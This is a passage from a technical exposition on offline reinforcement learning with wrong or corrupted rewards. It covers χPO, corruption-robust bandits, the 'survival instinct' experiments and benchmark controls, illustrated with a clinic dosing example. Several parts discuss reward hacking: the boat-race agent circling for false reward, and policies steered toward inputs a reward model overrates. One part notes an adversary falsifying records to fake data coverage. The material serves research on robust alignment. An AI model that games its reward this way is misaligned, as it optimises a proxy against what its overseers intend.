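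Suppose it guesses wrong, with n = 10,000 and β = 0.01. Under the KL penalty, the policy gives the worthless answer almost every time and loses 0.5 compared with always giving answer 0. Adding the χ² penalty reduces the probability of the worthless answer to about 0.2 per cent and the loss to 0.001. In this example, raising β to 0.11 would also reduce the loss under the KL penalty alone, to 0.01. Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate construction in which the KL penalty alone fails for every value of β.

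Their practical algorithm, χPO, needs no separate reward model. It changes one line of direct preference optimisation, replacing log(π/π_ref) with log(π/π_ref) + π/π_ref. Its loss is of order √(c(π̃)/n), times a factor that grows exponentially with the reward range, as in other bounds for preference data. *SquareχPO* (2025) adapts the algorithm to private and corrupted labels. For decisions over many steps, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a method by Laidlaw and colleagues that applies a χ² penalty to how often the policy visits each state and action.

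The guarantee for χPO assumes that the learner's policy class can represent the right answer, so that e shrinks as comparisons accumulate. It therefore covers errors from scarce data but not from misspecification. The inequalities above, however, hold for any fixed reward model, including a wrong one. If a misspecified model's error stays at e however many comparisons are added, a policy trained with the χ² penalty still loses at most order e√c(π̃).

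For a comparison policy that always gives one dose, 2e√c is 0.09 for the model in the table that is off by 0.01 on every record, and 0.89 for the model that is off by 1 on 1 per cent of records. The corruption bound is 0.2 for both models, so it is better than 2e√c when the errors are concentrated in a few records and worse when they are small and spread across all records. When the error is 1 on a fraction ε of the records, e equals √ε, so 2e√c scales with √ε, as in robust value iteration under partial coverage.

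Pessimism can also leave a learner with no basis for choosing an answer. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) describes a case in which several reward functions fit the data but no answer is acceptable under all of them. A learner that scores each answer by its lowest reward then gives every answer zero. If one of two answers must be right, choosing between them at random would succeed half the time, but scoring each answer separately cannot reveal this.

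### A usable guarantee or the wrong model

The corruption bound is useful because the clinic needs to know only the average error on its records, which an audit can estimate. The guarantee then holds for every pattern of errors with that average, including patterns nobody anticipated, such as missed visits that cluster on one dose. Without knowing more about the errors, the clinic cannot get a much better guarantee, because the lower bound of order dζ/n applies even when only rewards are wrong.

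The main objection is that no adversary chose where the reward model's errors fall. Nobody concentrated them on the rarest dose, so the bound may greatly overstate the harm from errors on the records. It may also greatly understate the harm from errors on other inputs, because an adversary finishes tampering before training begins, whereas training can keep steering the policy toward inputs that the reward model overrates. Auditing the old records reveals little about errors on inputs unlike any in those records.

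Which of these matters more depends on how the learner uses the reward model. The corruption bound is valid, though often loose, when a clinic labels a fixed set of records once and then runs a pessimistic offline algorithm. But the bound leaves out the main danger when a language model submits new answers to the reward model throughout training, and a limit on how far the policy moves is more useful there.

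### Errors that shrink near the best decisions

Both objections concern where the errors are, and one line of research builds this into the theory. In *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, Liu and colleagues study gap-dependent misspecification, in which a model may be badly wrong about bad actions but must be accurate about good ones. Let f(a) be the true mean reward of an action, a · θ the linear model's estimate, and Δ(a) the amount by which f(a) falls short of the best action's reward. The condition is

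| f(a) − a · θ | ≤ ρ Δ(a) for every action a.

With ρ = 0.2, the model's error can be at most 0.08 on a dose that is 0.4 worse than the best, at most 0.004 on one that is 0.02 worse, and zero on the best dose itself.

The setting is online. In each of T rounds, the learner picks an action and observes its true reward plus noise. Only the assumption that rewards are linear is wrong. The following argument shows that any algorithm that withstands corruption can handle this error.

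1. Playing in the true environment is the same as playing in a linear one where someone adds f(a) − a · θ to each reward. Let R be the learner's true regret, the sum of Δ(a) over all rounds. The total corruption C is then at most ρR.
2. A corruption-robust algorithm has regret of at most A₁√T + A₂C in the linear environment, for some constants A₁ and A₂.
3. The true regret is at most 1/(1 − ρ) times the regret in the linear environment, so R ≤ (A₁√T + A₂ρR)/(1 − ρ).
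4. If A₂ρ/(1 − ρ) is at most 1/2, moving the term with R to the left gives R ≤ 2A₁√T/(1 − ρ).

The corruption term has disappeared because the learner picks bad actions less often as it improves, and so runs into fewer errors. The algorithm needs a limit on C before it starts, but C depends on what the algorithm will do. Liu and colleagues choose the limit so that exceeding it would require more regret than the algorithm can have while C is still below it, so C never exceeds the limit.

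With d = 20 and a million rounds, an error of 0.01 in every round allows regret of order dC = 200,000, or 0.2 per round, and running more rounds does not lower this average. If the errors satisfy the gap condition with a small enough ρ, the regret is of order d√T = 20,000, or 0.02 per round, and the average keeps falling as T grows.

How small ρ must be depends on the dimension. The general argument requires ρ to be at most of order 1/d, because A₂ is of order d. Liu and colleagues also built an algorithm that allows ρ up to order 1/√d. It discards bad actions in stages, each of which halves the largest remaining gap and, with it, the largest remaining error. They also show that, up to a logarithmic factor, no algorithm can make the average regret vanish when ρ is above 1/√d. For linear MDPs, the total error along any policy's path must be at most ρ times that policy's suboptimality gap,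 with ρ at most of order 1/(dH). For d = 20 and H = 10, that is about 0.005.

The dimension matters because a linear fit carries errors about bad actions over to good ones. A table avoids this because it has a separate estimate for each action. If a reward model satisfies the condition with any ρ below 1, the action it rates highest is a best one. The model is exactly right about the best action, so it can rate another action at least as high only by overrating that action by at least its whole gap. The condition forbids this unless the gap is zero.

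With linear features, a learner with a fixed dataset gets only part of the benefit, because it cannot keep bad actions out of the records. If the reward model satisfies the gap condition, its average error on the records is at most ρ times the doctors' gap, which is how far their decisions fall short of the best policy on average. If that gap is 0.3 and ρ is 0.01, the average error is at most 0.003 and the corruption bound for d = 20 is 0.06. This bound is a fifth of the doctors' gap, but more records will not reduce it.

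Overoptimisation does lasting harm only where the condition fails. If a winning run in the boat race is worth 1, circling in the lagoon has an observed reward of about 1.2 and a true reward of 0. Its error is 1.2 and its gap is 1, so ρ would have to be at least 1.2. Ordinary training does not ensure that ρ stays below 1, because a reward model learns mostly from typical behaviour and tends to be most accurate there, and typical behaviour may be far from the best.

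## When wrong rewards still give good policies

The bounds for a wrong reward model grow with the size of its errors, so they guarantee nothing once every reward is badly wrong. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) tested this case by replacing all the rewards in a dataset with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. On some datasets, standard offline algorithms still learned policies as good as those they learned from the true rewards, or better. This happened partly because the algorithms are pessimistic and partly because of how people collected the data.

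### Zero, random and negated rewards

The study trained about 16,000 policies. Many of them learned to control the three simulated robots from the corruption benchmarks, using five datasets per robot. "Random" data come from an untrained policy, "medium" data from a partly trained one and "expert" data from a fully trained one. "Medium-expert" data combine medium and expert data, and "medium-replay" data are the mixed-quality records from the corruption benchmarks. A Hopper or Walker2d episode ends when the robot falls, while a HalfCheetah episode always lasts 1,000 steps.

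The table gives average scores over ten seeds for ATAC, a pessimistic method. ATAC trains its critic to roughly fit the records while giving the current policy the lowest possible value relative to the recorded behaviour.

| Dataset | Score of the data | Cloning | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44 | 53 | 85 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| Hopper, random | 1 | 4 | 6 | 23 | 18 | 31 |
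| Walker2d, medium | 62 | 68 | 87 | 77 | 77 | 73 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15 | 27 | 102 | 66 | 77 | 48 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 41 | 42 | 51 | 43 | 43 | 41 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64 | 68 | 92 | 46 | 45 | 41 |

On the medium Hopper data, policies trained with each of the three wrong rewards outperformed those trained with the true rewards. The negated reward subtracts a point for every step the robot stays upright, yet the robot trained with it stayed up for 998 of 1,000 steps on average, compared with 457 in the data.

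But a policy can keep the robot upright and still score poorly. With random data and negated rewards, ATAC kept the Hopper up for 959 steps, compared with 22 in the data, but scored only 31. A robot that stood still for the whole episode would score about the same, because the true reward includes one point per upright step and an expert earns about 3,200 points.

The clearest failure is HalfCheetah with medium-expert data, where wrong rewards halved the score and left it well below that of behaviour cloning. All episodes in this dataset have the same length, so mediocre behaviour lasts as long as expert behaviour.

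Among the other algorithms, PSPI, from Xie and colleagues' work on pessimism, mostly behaved like ATAC, while the Decision Transformer's performance hardly depended on the rewards. On the medium Walker2d data, CQL's score fell from 81 with the true rewards to between 1 and 15 with wrong ones, but the wrong rewards may not be the cause. Li and colleagues had also removed the records of falls from the data with wrong rewards, and without those records CQL scored only 2 even with the true rewards.

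A second set of tests used 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. Each dataset had 10 trajectories from a script written for the task and 100 from the same script with heavy noise added. On the peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 82 per cent of the time with true rewards and 83 to 92 per cent with wrong ones, compared with 58 per cent for cloning. On the drawer-opening task, ATAC's success rate fell from 72 per cent with true rewards to 35 per cent with zero rewards, while cloning's was 88 per cent.

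### Why the learner stays inside the data

Suppose a clinic sees each patient for three visits and a final check-up. The standard dose works and the high dose does harm. A patient who gets the high dose goes to hospital, and the clinic's record of that patient ends there. Of 500 patients, 400 got the high dose at the first visit, and 100 got the standard dose throughout. Someone has swapped the rewards, so each high dose earns 1 and each standard dose earns 0.

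A pessimistic learner works backwards from the check-up. It gives the hospital state a very low value, such as −10, because no record shows what happens to a patient there.

1. At the third visit, the high dose is worth 1 − 10 = −9. The standard dose leads to the check-up and is worth 0.
2. At the second visit, the high dose is again worth −9, and the standard dose is worth 0 plus the value of the third visit, which is 0.
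3. The first visit gives the same comparison, so the learner always prescribes the standard dose.

Zero rewards, or random ones between 0 and 1, lead to the same policy. Li and colleagues call this preference for staying inside the data a survival instinct. The preference applies to the whole episode rather than to each action. Behavior cloning would prescribe the high dose because it is the most common action in the records.

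The penalty for leaving has to outweigh any gain from leaving under the wrong rewards. If the hospital state had a value of 0, the learner would give the high dose at the third visit and collect its false reward of 1. Robust value iteration would make this mistake because it raises all negative values to zero. Li and colleagues therefore lowered the minimum value in Jin, Yang and Wang's pessimistic value iteration before testing it on a small grid. In their data, 100 episodes reached a key and 400 touched lava and ended. The modified algorithm earned the best possible return, 0.92, with the true rewards and with all three wrong ones, while the cloned policy walked into the lava and earned −1.19.

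The final check-up matters too. Without it, a high dose at the third visit would cost nothing, since every record would end there anyway.

### When every reward in a class will do

The theorem generalises this example to a whole class of wrong rewards, which need not contain the true one. For a wrong reward r̃, call a policy a near-survivor if it meets two conditions. It spends at most δ steps per episode outside the data on average, and its total under r̃ is at most δ below that of the best policy that never leaves. For episodes of H steps, the theorem assumes that:

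- every reward in the class lies between −1 and 1;
- the data cover an optimal policy for the true reward and, for each wrong reward, the best policy that never leaves the data;
- for every reward in the class, each near-survivor has a true suboptimality gap of at most η + O(δ).

Li and colleagues call the last condition positive data bias. Given these conditions and enough pessimism, the learned policy satisfies, with high probability,

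SubOpt(π̂, π*) ≤ η + O(ι)  and  Pr[ π̂ leaves the data during an episode ] ≤ ι.

Here ι is the sum of δ, g(δ) and a sampling error that vanishes as the dataset grows, where g(δ) is the most extra wrong reward a policy can gain by spending δ steps outside the data. If the data contain only safe states, the second inequality also limits the chance of reaching an unsafe state.

The proof uses the fact that the records specify rewards only for the state-action pairs they contain. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm does nearly as well as any covered policy under every reward function that agrees with the records, even if rewards elsewhere are as low as −R. One such function is r̃ minus a large penalty for each step outside the data. Because the learned policy must do well under this function, it rarely leaves the data and nearly maximises r̃ among the policies that stay. It is therefore a near-survivor,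 and positive bias then implies that it also does well under the true reward.

This can require extreme pessimism. In the worst case, R must be about 2H/δ, which is 20,000 for H = 10 and δ = 0.001, even though real rewards never fall below −1. In the bound for ATAC, the sampling error is proportional to R and shrinks with the cube root of the dataset size, so a tenfold increase in R requires a thousand times as many records for the same guarantee.

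Positive bias can arise in several ways. If an optimal policy produced all the data, η is zero for any reward, because a policy that stays inside the data must act optimally. If the wrong reward ranks the policies inside the data in almost the same order as the true reward, η is small. The clinic illustrates a third case, length bias, in which only good episodes run to the end.

Contrary to what Li and colleagues claim, data can lack length bias even when every full-length recorded episode is nearly optimal. Suppose ten hospitals each make one mistake, each at a different visit, and every mistake lowers the total reward by 1. Every complete record is then within 1 of the best total. If the mistakes don't change the patient's state, a learner with a wrong reward can make all ten and lose 10 while taking only actions that appear in the data. The claim does hold if a single policy, possibly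 a random one, generated all the records.

Rare events are a second difficulty. The paper states that g(δ) is at most (2H + 1)δ, but the proof assumes that any policy that can leave the data spends at least one step per episode outside it on average. Suppose a treatment earns a false reward of 1 at each of ten visits and has a 1 per cent chance of causing a reaction that ends the record after the first visit. The alternative earns 0 and never ends a record. The treatment spends an average of 0.09 steps per episode outside the data but gains about 10, which is above the stated limit of 1.9. In a finite table g(δ) still goes to zero with δ, but the penalty must be much larger when the harm is rare, and in this example it would have to exceed 100 per step.

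### Why this does not contradict the worst-case bounds

Changing every reward may do no harm in the setting of this section, even though changing 1 per cent of the records is enough to hide the best of 20 doses in Zhang and colleagues' lower-bound proof. Both results hold because they rest on different assumptions about the data.

In the lower-bound clinic, the records contain all 20 doses and every patient completes the only visit. No policy can leave the data, so a preference for staying within it excludes no policies. A learner that maximises the altered rewards loses 0.1 per patient, so η is at least 0.1 for any class that contains those rewards. The theorem's guarantee is therefore consistent with the lower bound. The lower bound shows only that every algorithm fails on some environment and dataset, which leaves open whether an algorithm can succeed on others.

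The two theories give their best guarantees on opposite kinds of data. Uniform coverage gives the strongest bounds against a few false records, but it removes the protection when all the rewards are wrong. Nothing is then outside the data, so the learner maximises the wrong reward.

Li and colleagues also left the states, actions and next states intact. An adversary who could falsify those might fake survival by inventing a few patients who take a rare, harmful dose and return for every later visit. The data would then appear to cover that dose.

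### What a high benchmark score can hide

The same experiments could be evidence about the datasets rather than the algorithms. With every reward set to zero, ATAC averaged 56 on the three medium-replay datasets. In the corruption benchmarks, IQL averaged 59 on such data when 30 per cent of the rewards were false. A score in the fifties therefore does not prove that a method has recovered the true rewards. The proper control is to run the same algorithm on the same data with no reward information, which Li and colleagues recommend for all offline benchmarks.

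Their own experiments also used information about the task. They tuned the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and each kind of reward, by running policies in the simulator and measuring the true score or success rate. They also removed the records of falls, which in effect marked falling as outside the data. In Meta-World they ended episodes at success, whereas the original environment runs every episode for 500 steps, and they note that data from the original would generally have no positive bias.

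*Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) had already reported that zero or constant rewards often worked as well as true ones. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, give figures for AWR, which, like IQL, relies on weighted imitation. On medium Hopper data, AWR scored 1,152 with true rewards and 1,193 when every reward was set to the dataset's average. In a maze where the data consist of trips to random destinations, it scored 135 with true rewards and about 30 with constant ones.

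These results support a simpler explanation than survival, because Shin and colleagues show that AWR with zero rewards is just behavior cloning. AWR was also a weak learner in these tests. On expert Hopper data, it earned only 572 points with true rewards, compared with about 3,200 for the expert, so wrong rewards could not lower its score much.

This criticism has changed how some researchers test methods that learn rewards from preferences. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced new datasets because policies trained with wrong rewards could score well on the old ones. A plain reward model trained on 500 comparisons led to a 10 per cent success rate at closing a box, compared with 93 per cent with true rewards. More elaborate existing methods rarely beat the plain model. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based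 Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses these datasets because learners fail on them when rewards are random or constant, and it cites the survival instinct as the reason to check this.

Even so, researchers still use the older benchmarks. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, test their learned rewards on tasks from D4RL, the collection that contains the three robots' datasets. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the medium-expert and medium-replay robot data for some of its tests.

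### Collecting data so that only good behaviour lasts

If the data is what produces good policies despite wrong rewards, people might collect such data on purpose. A clinic that stops a treatment at the first sign of harm, and ends the record there, already collects data of this kind. No examples of continued harm are needed, which Li and colleagues see as an advantage wherever collecting bad examples would be unethical.

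In a simple experiment on 16 simulated tasks with safety limits, researchers deleted every record with a safety cost, then ran ATAC and PSPI on the rest without giving either algorithm any safety information. ATAC kept within the cost limit on nine tasks and PSPI on six. Choosing the best specialised safety method separately for each task kept within the limit on seven. On the four tasks that involve driving in circles, both ATAC and PSPI exceeded the limit, in some cases almost sixfold. Deleting unsafe records cannot make a policy safe if the learner finds no reliable way to keep to behaviour like that in the safe records.

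Designing data this way involves a trade-off, because more varied data give the learner better policies to find but also more bad ones that stay inside the data. Variety therefore helps only if the rewards are good enough for the learner to tell the good policies from the bad. The medium-replay Hopper data are more varied than the medium data, and using them instead raised ATAC's score from 85 to 102 with true rewards but lowered it from 94 to 66 with zero rewards.

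Li and colleagues measure how well a dataset protects against wrong rewards by dividing the best possible score by the gap between that score and the worst of the three wrong-reward runs. If the best score is 100, ATAC's results give about 12 for medium Hopper data and 1.7 for medium-expert HalfCheetah data. The measure depends on the algorithm, and computing it requires each policy's true score, which a clinic would not have.

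The bias can also work against the user. If a clinic closes a patient's record on recovery, and the learner treats the missing visits as unknown, it can stay within the data only by keeping patients ill. With enough pessimism, even correct rewards would not change this. The remedy is to mark recovery as a state in which the patient remains, as Li and colleagues did for success in Meta-World. Social biases in the records are harder to remove. If doctors rarely offered a treatment to some group of patients, a strongly pessimistic learner will tend to withhold it from them too, and relabelling the rewards may not correct that.
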